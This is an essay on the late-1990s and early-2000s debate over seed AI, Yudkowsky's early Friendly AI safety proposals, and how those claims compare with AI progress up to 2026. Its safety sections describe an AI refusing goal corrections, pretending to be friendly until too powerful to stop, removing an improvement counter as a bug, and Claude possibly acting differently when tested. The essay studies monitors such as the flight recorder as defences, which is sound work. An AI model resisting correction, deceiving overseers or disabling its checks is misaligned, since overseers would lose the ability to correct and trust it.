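Yudkowsky answered that nobody could support or refute the idea of a seed AI without discussing a specific architecture. Without one, he said, people were only "battling analogies", and nobody could win. He was right that we can't tell from economic history whether a particular program will work. But his own architecture was a half-finished draft with no running code, so a critic who accepted this rule would have had very little to test. In another reply, Yudkowsky quotes Hanson as saying that Yudkowsky's analysis rested on "unusual enough assumptions" that it couldn't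 stand in for Vinge's.

They also argued about a calculation. According to Moore's Law, an observation about the computer industry, the power of chips doubles about every two years. In an essay that Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky imagined AIs taking over the work of designing chips. They take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

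2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After four years, computing power would be infinite. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time chips took to improve. He also didn't expect that doubling the number of chip researchers would halve that time. In his written comments, he argued that better computers had made engineers "smarter", but that their tasks had become harder as well. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, the AIs' extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion.

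Yudkowsky conceded that his scenario wasn't plausible as it stood and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. His actual argument relied on nanotechnology, quantum computing and better, not just faster, thinking. Damien Sullivan, another list member, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would produce steady exponential growth, but not why the growth should become explosive.

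In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimated from economic history that the world might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about 150 years. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about the date by more than a century, but they disagreed more over what counts as evidence, since Hanson relied on the record of past growth and Yudkowsky on his understanding of a machine that hadn't yet been built.

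### Enough hardware, but what would run on it?

Believers' best evidence was about hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's processing power and extrapolated the trend in computing to predict when machines would match it. He expected cheap machines to do so in the 2020s. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared several such estimates of the brain's power and thought suitable hardware might exist as early as 2004.

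A fast enough computer still needs a program. Alexander Chislenko, one of Hanson's commentators, supposed that programmers could already model the intelligence of a small insect. If computers became a million times faster and nothing else changed, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Bostrom wrote in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the time needed to develop the software was harder to estimate rigorously, and that this was equally a problem for people who were confident that AI would fail.

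A related objection was that nobody knew the principles of intelligence. De Garis gave this as his reason for thinking that real AI was decades away, and More thought that faster thinking would make little difference without "fundamentally better ideas about intelligence". Yudkowsky answered in his 1998 comments, "We can cheat." He argued that a seed AI didn't have to equal a person at the start, and that its builders could also take ideas from DNA, watch developing brains, or even build an AI out of human nerve cells. Bostrom suggested getting around the problem by scanning a brain and running the copy on a computer.

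Brains exist and people might copy them, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machine intelligence is impossible. That argument gives much less support to the Singularity Institute's plan to design a mind from a theory, because the Institute had no way to copy a brain if the theory was wrong.

### Lanier and the reverse Moore's Law

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made the best-known attack on these hopes in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). He described a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". The most dramatic was that computers would soon become the masters of life and matter, perhaps around 2020. He wrote that many of his friends and colleagues believed some version of this, so the idea had evidently spread beyond the mailing lists. He criticized Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler by name, among others, and all three were much better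 known than Yudkowsky.

Lanier's main objection was that somebody would have to write the software that started the process, and people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He saw a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs became slower and more bloated as computers became faster. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no sign that better hardware would overcome the problem. He thought the outcome depended on whether software was unwieldy because of human error or by its nature.

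Not all the Extropians rejected Lanier's essay. On their list, Molloy (2000) agreed that software had fallen behind hardware but said this was "no news", and Dan Fabulich called the essay "a fantastically good piece of work". Kurzweil's response on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, agreed with at least one of Lanier's six objections, the one about people who deny or dismiss subjective experience.

Vinge had already imagined a stronger version of Lanier's law in his 1998 replies. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software performance rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. If hardware improved from 1,000 units to a million, software would get only twice as good. Vinge offered this as an explanation people in 2050 might give if the Singularity had never happened, without claiming it was true.

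Yudkowsky also shared some of Lanier's pessimism about ordinary software. In June 1999 he complained that the industry couldn't write anything above a certain level of complexity without running into serious trouble. But he blamed human programmers' lack of a sense for code, and believed that an AI with such a sense could do much better. This answers Lanier only after the AI exists, because people would have to write the first version without that sense, and it would be one of the most complicated programs anyone had attempted.

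### The Stanford symposium

Academics did discuss the general question. On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) lists the speakers, who included Kurzweil, Moravec, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and John Holland and John Koza, two leading researchers in evolutionary algorithms. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called it the best debate on machine intelligence "seen in academia in years", though Foresight was not a neutral judge.

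Someone who attended the event transcribed in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* described two separate disagreements there in a post to the Extropians list. The first was over how soon machines would reach human-level intelligence. Kurzweil and Moravec expected it quickly, while Holland and Koza expected slow progress. The second was over Joy's view that people should give up certain dangerous technologies. Even Moravec didn't claim that the field was booming. In the transcript, the talk on the history of mobile robots, evidently his, describes the market for machines that needed a specialist to install them as "extremely anemic".

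The symposium is good evidence that serious researchers would discuss machine intelligence in public. We can't infer much from it about what most academics believed, because, according to the account on the list, Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought intelligence needs a biological brain. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and de Garis didn't speak, so the debate didn't test their designs.

In Edge's *Videos in* (2001), Kurzweil described the Singularity as a merger between human and machine intelligence, not as the work of one program rewriting itself, so his optimism wasn't an endorsement of seed AI. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must converse by text so well that human judges can't tell it from a person.

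### Builders, investors and reporters

Support from other builders was limited too. Goertzel and Voss also thought that a small group could build general AI, but each believed in his own method. Goertzel took Yudkowsky's theory seriously enough to include it in his book, but he had doubted Yudkowsky's plan to start self-improvement early. Webmind's investors had funded work on general AI, although they were also paying for products during an internet boom.

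The small size of the teams was another reason for doubt. Anders Sandberg, one of Hanson's commentators, argued that advanced projects need specialists from more and more fields, so a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everyone else in all of them. Yudkowsky had thought much the same when he wrote the *Plan*, but he later came to believe, because of a new and untested theory of his, that a small team might be enough.

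The Institute's early designs also appeared without academic review. Yudkowsky posted them online, where readers such as Emlyn O'Regan and Matt Gingell raised good questions, but he didn't have to satisfy these readers before publishing. A good reviewer would have asked for the missing algorithms and a small experiment, and either would have helped, although no reviewer could have proved that a seed AI would work or fail.

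In April 2001 *Wired News* ran an article by Declan McCullagh on the Singularity Institute, headlined "Making HAL Your Pal" after the murderous computer in the film *2001*. The article was about Yudkowsky's proposals for keeping a superintelligent AI friendly, which matter only if somebody can build one. It also paraphrased his 1998 comment that he would have given "a 5% chance of Singularity" when Lenat ran Eurisko. Nothing in Eurisko's results supports that figure, since the program depended on Lenat to remove its bad ideas. The article brought Yudkowsky's ideas to a much larger audience, but it isn't evidence that anyone had checked the design.

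### Where did the dates come from?

Some of the dates people gave were forecasts, while others were deadlines, project schedules or estimates for hardware alone.

| Source | Wording | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | A forecast of superhuman intelligence by any route |
| De Garis, 1995 | "Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001" | A goal for the size of the brain, not its intelligence |
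| Moravec, 1998 | "available in cheap machines in the 2020s" | Hardware to match the brain, if past trends continued |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "within the first third of the next century" | Superhuman AI; he presented a case for expecting it by then |
| Hanson, 1998 | "in roughly another century and a half" | A possible switch to much faster economic growth |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | "that's a target date" | The slogan "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts; his actual guess was 2005 to 2030 |
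| Yudkowsky, September 1998 | "inside of five years" | Time to build a transhuman AI with the brain's computing power and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project; about ten years with much less computing power |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | "2010, with 2005 being preferable" | A deadline for beating nanotechnology, and "not the most likely date" |
| Webmind, 2001 | "scheduled for completion in mid-2002" | An engine with human-level intelligence; the company had just lost its funding |
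| Kurzweil, 2002 | By 2029 | His side of the bet: a computer will have passed the Turing test |

Moravec's forecast had the firmest basis. His figures for the brain's processing power and for future chips could be wrong, but readers could check them and replace them with better ones. Forecasts of intelligence also needed an estimate of how long the software would take, and nobody had comparable data for that. Good's forecast, which Vinge quoted, gave reason for caution. He expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but the century ended without one, while the Institute and Webmind were still at work.

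Agreement between forecasters was also weaker evidence than it looked. Yudkowsky noted that Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was "exactly my own guess", but his guess was hardly independent, since he had read Vinge years before and said that doing so had transformed his life. During the list debate, he said he believed the Singularity would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it."

In his 1998 comments he also wrote that once a race of intelligent beings has reached the last stage before its Singularity, it "usually takes under a year" to code a seed AI. This wording made humanity's future sound ordinary, but he had no evidence for "usually", since nobody had observed another race or a seed AI.

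In February 2002, Yudkowsky made a more modest guess, that general intelligence would be 80 per cent of the work on a seed AI. He was replying to Simon McClenahan, who had described self-improvement and Friendliness as two applications that programmers would add to a general AI.

Yudkowsky gave no evidence for his estimate that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the work and self-improvement and Friendliness 10 per cent each. Engineers can often estimate how much work each part of a new bridge will take because they have records from earlier bridges, but nobody had finished any of the three parts of a seed AI. As of the previous summer, the Institute had not yet started coding its AI. The shares also depend heavily on one another. If general intelligence took five times as much work as he expected and the other two parts took as much as he expected, its share would rise to 95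 per cent and theirs would each fall to about 2.4 per cent.

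## How did safety enter the designs?

Yudkowsky's first safety rule, in 1998, was for the programmers, who were never to give the AI "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals". By 2001, he wanted them to give it good goals before it could improve itself, and to have several ways of noticing if something went wrong.

### No Asimov laws

Yudkowsky called this rule "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws" in the contents list of the 1998 draft. The novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Yudkowsky called any such imposed rule a "coercion" and worried that Asimov's stories had taught investors and managers to demand coercions. He thought that an AI built on irrational rules would become irrational in ways its makers didn't expect.

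Yudkowsky gave a more technical reason in February 1999. An AI that learns and reasons about itself will form rules of thumb about goals in general, such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it". These can lead it to goals nobody gave it, including its own version of an imposed goal, with slightly different priorities. Programmers who want the original goal to take priority have to protect it with special code, and then protect that code too. Yudkowsky preferred to explain to the AI why a goal made sense, so that it could work the goal out again after rewriting itself.

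The Australian writer Damien Broderick asked how any "limited mortal" could know in advance which goals another intelligence would consider arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that it would be suicidal to treat such ignorance as permission to impose any rules one liked. Broderick still had a point, because programmers who can't recognise an arbitrary goal can't follow the Prime Directive. When another list member suggested a rule of rational self-interest, Yudkowsky answered that there should be "no basic rules at all", not even rules to serve humans or the truth.

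The AI would instead have an "interim goal system", which starts with no goals. It considers two possibilities: something is worth doing, or nothing is. Let p be the probability that something is, and let V(A) and V(B) be the values that two actions would then have. If nothing is worth doing, both actions are worth zero, so the expected difference between them is

p × [V(A) − V(B)] + (1 − p) × 0.

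Any p above zero affects the size of this difference but not which action is better. The AI can therefore act as if something is worth doing without knowing what. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be more useful for that unknown purpose than the present AI, so the AI's interim goal would be to create one.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the AI no reason to care about people. If the AI thinks keeping humanity alive is as likely to be worth −10 as +10, the average is zero. People's safety would then depend on separate precautions and on whatever purpose the superintelligence discovered.

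Yudkowsky planned precautions that he wanted the AI to hold as knowledge. In March 1999 he quoted some from an unpublished part of the draft. One was "Tampering with the goal system needs a human to look it over", because an AI that had accidentally changed its goals wouldn't want to change them back. He also told the AI to keep the precautions "forever, or as long as you can" and not to imagine conditions for dropping them, since a confused AI might wrongly believe it had met those conditions. He admitted that this instruction came "perilously close" to an absolute command. The precautions would lapse once the AI became superintelligent and the reasons for them no longer held.

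Bostrom had suggested building in respect for human rights as a fundamental value. Soon afterwards, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs that differ only in their goals. One starts with an unexplained goal of maximising joy, while the other derives its goals from reasons. When they redesign their goal systems, the first may mistake its goal for a leftover from the old design and drop it, while the second can reconstruct its goals from the reasons it still has. Yudkowsky had just realised that an AI might replace its goal system early on, and admitted that he had been "flat wrong" to expect otherwise.

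Nobody had written either program, and the story could end differently. An AI that wants joy and can foresee the effects of the redesign would expect less joy if it lost that goal, so it would have a reason to keep it. By 2001 Yudkowsky was more worried that an AI would defend a mistaken goal too well.

### Brown's tool and the nanotechnology race

Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, agreed that people couldn't impose lasting constraints on a mind that rewrites itself. In December 1998, Brown asked why anybody should build such a mind at all. He proposed using Yudkowsky's design to build a non-sentient tool, with three changes:

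- The program would have a single goal and would stop running when it achieved it.
- Its domdules would exchange information, but none would deal with "thinking about thought".
- It could write and modify other programs, but not its own code while it was running.

Brown expected the tool to improve more slowly than a seed AI but to be ready much sooner. It might then help people enhance their intelligence before any AI could take over the world.

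Yudkowsky (1998) thought the tool would need the features Brown wanted to remove. Solving a hard problem means setting subgoals, and a program that can do that might start finding its own goals. If two domdules can each think about the other, the program is already thinking about itself, and he worried about "self-awareness we don't realize we've coded". If people had to install the improvements, a program that couldn't observe itself couldn't explain them. He said Eurisko would "collapse in a heap" without the ability to watch and improve itself.

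These are good reasons to doubt that Brown's changes would make a powerful program safe, but they don't show that a weaker tool would be useless. Yudkowsky described a trade-off between usefulness and predictability, and builders can choose how much of one to give up for the other.

His main reason for building a seed AI was "to beat the nanotechnologists". He feared "grey goo", hypothetical machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything, and expected it within a few years of 2000 if nuclear war didn't come first. He wouldn't try to slow nanotechnology research, because he thought this would only put the technology in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company. He also thought somebody would eventually build a seed AI, so the important questions were who and when.

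Some invented figures show how the argument depends on the risks. Suppose a seed AI built in a hurry has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, ten more years of safety work would reduce this to 10 per cent, and any AI that doesn't kill everyone prevents a nanotechnology disaster.

| Chance that nanotechnology kills everyone during the ten years | Survival if builders wait | Survival if they hurry |
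|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% | 50% |

Hurrying makes sense only if nanotechnology is both very dangerous and very near. Yudkowsky estimated neither risk in his reply, and grey goo did not appear when he expected it to. If speed mattered most, Brown's tool might also have been the better choice. Yudkowsky doubted that it would help, because he thought brain enhancements would probably have to start in infancy, which would mean waiting ten years for each round of results.

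Yudkowsky also trusted AI more than people, telling Brown, "I'd trust an AI over any of us." In *The Plan to Singularity*, he defined failure as an event that destroys "all intelligent life in the Solar System". Taken literally, this definition would not count a superintelligence killing every human as a failure, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent life.

### Goals the AI can doubt

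Yudkowsky changed his position in 2000. That September Hal Finney, another list member, pointed out that a seed AI would begin as a "smart coding aid" and that people would have to direct it in its early phases. Yudkowsky agreed. Nine days later, he wrote that programmers could give the AI default goals after all, in case there was no "meaning of life" for it to discover. If he had to write its full instructions immediately, he would need "dangerous shortcuts", mainly relying on trustworthy humans for a time.

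The new approach created a problem, because programmers would make mistakes in an AI's goals and the AI would see any correction as interference with those goals. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked other list members how to get an early AI to accept such a correction and how to notice if it was secretly resisting.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the example of an AI with three goals that it regards as correct by definition. The programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that it will achieve all three of its current goals if it refuses and only two if it agrees, so it refuses.

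He therefore wanted the AI to treat its goals as guesses about what Friendliness is, and to treat the programmers' statements as evidence. A correction then improves the guess, so the AI has no reason to resist it. He called this "external reference semantics", because the goals refer to something outside the AI that it could be wrong about.

Attaching a probability to each goal isn't enough. If the AI takes the programmer's approval as the definition of Friendliness, it will try to get approval by any means. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an AI that wants its programmer to be satisfied offers to rewire his brain for "maximum satisfaction".

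The AI must therefore learn that the programmers have reasons for their messages. Suppose a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. An AI that understands what happened can distinguish what the programmer typed from what they intended. Later it would learn that an intention can also be wrong, for example because the programmer believed something false. Eventually it would see its whole design as the work of fallible people and accept corrections to any part of it. Yudkowsky called this "causal validity semantics".

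This is a much better way to handle human error than the Prime Directive, which required programmers to avoid bad goals in advance. But somebody still has to notice a mistake before the AI can learn from the correction, so its willingness to accept criticism doesn't help if the programmers see nothing wrong.

### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky wanted the Friendly goal architecture in place before the AI could improve itself to a dangerous level, but he also prepared for the possibility that it would fail. An AI that was clever enough to understand people might pretend to be Friendly until it was too powerful to stop, so he proposed a "flight recorder" to detect this deception.

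The recorder would store every input to the AI and every change to its source code, with the exact time of each. If the hardware always produced the same result from the same inputs, programmers could use the record to reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. They could search for the moment when it thought "I shall now obscure my intentions", even if it hid the thought immediately afterwards. To escape detection, the AI would have to defeat every analysis tool that people might invent later.

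Checking the AI's complete history would take as much computing as the AI had used since it began, so a check on a three-year-old project might take three years. People would also have to write the analysis tools entirely by themselves, because a deceptive AI could sabotage any tool it helped to write. Yudkowsky didn't expect the Institute to be able to afford a flight recorder at first.

His less demanding version was a readable summary of the AI's thoughts, which the AI would help to develop but then be unable to alter. It would work only if any intention to hide something appeared in the summary before the AI hid that intention, and if people recognised it. Both versions also assume that people look in time, because they might find the crucial thought years later, when the AI was already beyond their control.

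### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky also proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI would stop and wait for its programmers if its ability rose suddenly. This would start with a simple counter. In his example, a program like Eurisko normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, and the counter tracks how many the programmers haven't yet approved.

| Unapproved improvements | Response |
|---|---|
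| 10,000 | The program sends the programmers a preliminary alert |
| 50,000 | It stops trying to improve itself and calls them |
| 51,000 | It saves its state and shuts down |

The gap between the last two figures allows for automatic learning. The program would check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine might change a lot in an hour. At the normal rate, the programmers could take a two-week holiday and the program would make only 14,000 improvements in that time.

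A counter counts important and trivial improvements alike, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that a program might become dangerous within its first 50,000 improvements. He still thought the counter would provide 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort. It relies heavily on what the programmers do when they approve the changes, because someone could press a button every evening without understanding the 1,000 changes he was approving. Even Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, couldn't see at first how its heuristic H59 was cheating.

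A more advanced AI might find the counter and remove it as a bug. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to understand that it should slow down because too much improvement without outside guidance might make it less Friendly in future. He said he would still be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

He found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk. Manhattan Project scientists had at least checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By his account, Eurisko's only safeguard was that it couldn't become superintelligent.

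All these precautions left the decisions to the builders. If a project's AI suddenly began improving rapidly, Yudkowsky wanted the project to call the Institute's safety adviser and nobody else. He considered any other course "an unnecessary risk". Hibbard (2003) argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that neglecting the political process was a fundamental error. The secrecy supports his criticism, because outsiders might notice a danger that a small team missed or wanted to ignore.

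### What other builders planned

Yudkowsky advised against evolving an AI. He argued that if builders copied an AI, changed the copies at random and kept the best chess players, the AIs would gradually lose everything that didn't help them win at chess, including any concern for people. This argument directly challenged de Garis's method. De Garis also believed that nobody could predict what an evolved artilect would do, but he forecast a war rather than proposing a safeguard.

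In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way to give human moral reference points to a self-improving system that didn't deliberate. Deliberation was therefore part of his safety plan as well as his theory of intelligence.

Webmind's safety plan depended mostly on how Baby Webmind was raised. Goertzel left source-code changes until late for practical reasons, but the delay would also have given its teachers time to get to know it. Baby Webmind's built-in goal of happiness included its users' happiness. That goal has the weakness shown in Yudkowsky's story about the rewired programmer, because an AI can make users happy in ways they would never have chosen.

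Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years, but Webmind had closed before version 1.0 of the paper came out. He and Peter Voss both disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to make it competent at choosing values. Voss is not known to have published a comparable set of precautions in these years.

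Yudkowsky didn't expect companies to want a data-mining program that argued with the chief executive about layoffs. But if a company thought its AI might eventually surpass people, he recommended adding each part of the Friendly architecture one stage before the AI needed it. The Institute intended to stay at least two stages ahead.

### Which precautions could anyone have built?

| Precaution | When builders would need it | What Yudkowsky specified |
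|---|---|---|
| Improvements counter | In any program that recursively improves itself | Thresholds and responses that a programmer could implement |
| Flight recorder | Ideally from the first version, and at the latest before the AI can reach its own code | What to record and how to use it |
| External reference semantics | Before the AI can resist changes to its goals | Rules for its behaviour and a diagram of a simple case |
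| Causal validity semantics | Before the AI understands its own architecture | A long description of the behaviour he wanted |
| A full set of principles for judging moral questions | Before the AI has real general intelligence | An outline, with conclusions he called "very tentative" |

In 2001 the Institute had no safety adviser, or "Friendship Evangelist", but it hoped to hire one to help other AI projects when it had the money.

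Nobody had tested any of this on a seed AI, because none existed, and Yudkowsky later criticised much of his own early thinking. But a programmer could have tested at least the counter without a seed AI, by attaching it to a small program that revised its own rules, planting a few harmful changes among the harmless ones, and seeing how many the person pressing the button caught.

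## How have the designs' claims held up since?

Yudkowsky stopped trying to build a seed AI within a year of announcing his fullest theory. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done, if they were coherent enough to do anything. He didn't want to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. Never having had any code to run didn't comfort him either, because he had fully intended to write it and switch it on.

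He later asked himself why he hadn't said "stop" in 2001, when he had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI. Part of his answer is about status. People who want to build general AI respect those who have code, or who say they could write it if they had the money. Anyone who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses standing, and he had absorbed this attitude. But he puts most weight on the fact that failure had never felt possible to him. He accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, yet he believed that if people survived, the Singularity would come and would be too intelligent to go wrong. His arguments for hurrying even allowed for a fundamental mistake, but he never believed he might make one. He was recalling this six years later, but it fits his haste to beat the nanotechnologists in 1998.

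Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things and take longer than others would take to build the first powerful AI. Another reader replied that there is no point in being faster unless you know the plan will have a good outcome. So far, events have followed the order Legg predicted, but that doesn't address the other reader's point.

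The Singularity Institute also gave up coding a seed AI and turned to theory, mainly the mathematics of how a powerful AI could have reliable goals. For some years, though, its director of research still wanted to build one.

### Goertzel kept building

That man was Ben Goertzel. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated biography from those years, also lists him as chief science officer and acting head of Novamente, which was developing software to answer questions in ordinary language. Another of his companies, Biomind, licensed data-analysis software to two US government health agencies. As at Webmind, he found customers for narrow programs while the general program remained unfinished.

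Much of Webmind's design survived. Goertzel co-wrote a book on Probabilistic Logic Networks, a method of uncertain reasoning that gives statements a strength and a confidence, like those on Webmind's links. Novamente used some of its technology for virtual dogs that learned tricks from players' examples and rewards, a simpler version of how people were supposed to teach Baby Webmind. In 2008 Goertzel started OpenCog, an open-source successor, and later began a complete rewrite called Hyperon.

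None of these systems has shown general intelligence, and the AI that companies now use draws very little on them. Their record makes it harder to believe that Webmind was a few months from success when it closed. It doesn't prove that the design couldn't work, because the systems never had anything like the money or computing power behind today's AI.

### Did people have to design the parts?

Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's sensory modalities and to decide how it would form concepts and choose its next thought. Large language models are built with almost none of this. Engineers spend years choosing the network, the training data and the way of scoring answers, but they don't write routines for tasks such as counting billiard balls.

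The triangular light bulb is a good test of Yudkowsky's claims about concepts. He wanted a machine to learn concepts, combine them and use them to produce images, and he saw no obvious way for a trained network to do all of this. In January 2021, OpenAI demonstrated DALL·E, a network that could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado from a short description. This is much the same task, since the network has to take the shape from one concept and still draw something a person could sit in. It had learned both concepts from captioned pictures, without anyone designing a format for kernels.

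Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how perception would work internally. Networks trained to recognise pictures learn to detect edges in their early layers and combine them into shapes and objects in later ones. He described that arrangement quite well, but he thought people would have to build it, whereas the networks learn it in training.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim still holds for the software around the models. People have written programs that give a model files, tools and a record of its earlier work, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scores by changing only software of this kind. A defender of the 2002 theory could also argue that language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and that a better design would need less. That may be true, but hand-built subsystems would then be a way to reduce the amount of training data needed,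 whereas Yudkowsky thought general intelligence depended on them.

### Programming came early

His claim that an AI could excel at programming while still less capable than people overall has done much better. Hall had expected the opposite. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a claim by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026. The Korea Times opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) puts Claude's share of contributions to the company's code at more than 90 per cent by November. These figures don't show how hard the work was, or how much time people spent deciding what to ask for and checking the result.

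OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed, without help, 79 per cent of research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The agents' reliability therefore varies widely even within one company's programming work.

Yudkowsky was right about the order but probably wrong about the reason. He thought a machine would be good at code because its builders could give it a sense for code, the codic modality. Today's models have no such sense and learned programming as they learned English, from an enormous amount of human-written text. A computer can also run code to check whether it works, so a company can train a model on millions of problems without a person marking the answers.

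### Improvement without self-knowledge

The third claim, central to seed AI, was that the machine would improve because it understood what its own parts were for. A language model stores its abilities in billions of numbers, much as Good expected of his ultraintelligent machine. It can't read those numbers as a program, and its makers can do so only in small pieces.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined one of those pieces by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had learned to add in some other way. Yudkowsky's imaginary Aisa could meaningfully say which heuristic it was using because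 it had observed itself using it, whereas Haiku's explanation did not come from such observation.

Models do sometimes detect something about their own state. Later in 2025, Anthropic inserted a known pattern of activity into Claude Opus 4.1. With the best method, the model detected and named the pattern about 20 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Self-knowledge can also concern a model's circumstances. The Korea Times reports that Claude may change its behaviour when it detects or infers that someone is testing it.

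Even so, models help to build their successors by writing the code for experiments, watching training runs and testing suggestions. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who had seen promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Lenat worked with Eurisko in much the same way. The program proposed ideas and he weeded out the bad ones, though Claude's proposals are much better. Claude can also read the training code and the published research on neural networks, so it probably knows more about how engineers produce a mind like its own than about how that mind works.

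In its strict form, then, the third claim is false, because a system can contribute to a better version of itself with very little insight into its own thinking. Deeper improvements may still need more understanding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how far present methods go, in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen. The agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human technique gave. These early results compare the agents with only one human invention, so they are not conclusive, but inventing a method is clearly harder for these systems than carrying one out.

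*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the research and reaches a similar conclusion. Wen found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Existing studies don't yet establish unrestricted self-improvement, or improvement that reliably accelerates, according to the survey.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to in these systems. A seed AI was supposed to edit its own code and continue as the improved version, whereas Claude helps Anthropic's engineers train a different network, which then helps train the next one. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made the same distinction in October 2025. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, he wrote that the industry had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy",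 but did not yet have self-improving AI.

### Has AI sped up its own development?

Yudkowsky's last claim was that AI would pass quickly through the human range. This has happened in narrow subjects. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. Within days it could defeat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. But it got feedback from the result of each game, and its method of learning stayed the same throughout, so in Yudkowsky's terms this was weak self-improvement.

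General systems have been in the human range for longer. For several years they have been better than most people at some tasks and worse than a child at others, and it isn't clear what single point would count as human level. They are still improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate without help rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

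The claim depends mainly on whether AI's help makes the next improvement come sooner. The best evidence is from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an index that combines many benchmark scores, and included models that Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, that is 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

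METR gave much less weight to the opinions of Anthropic's staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered without much thought and because a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the company. In a review that May, METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size and questions of an earlier Anthropic survey.

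The estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on how one reads the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) sets out METR's own alternatives, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz) gives an earlier figure from Anthropic.

| Who made the estimate | Pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Published with Claude Opus 5.5; reported by Mowshowitz |
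| Anthropic, later in 2026 | 1.7 times | Published with Claude Haiku 5.5; reported by Infobae |
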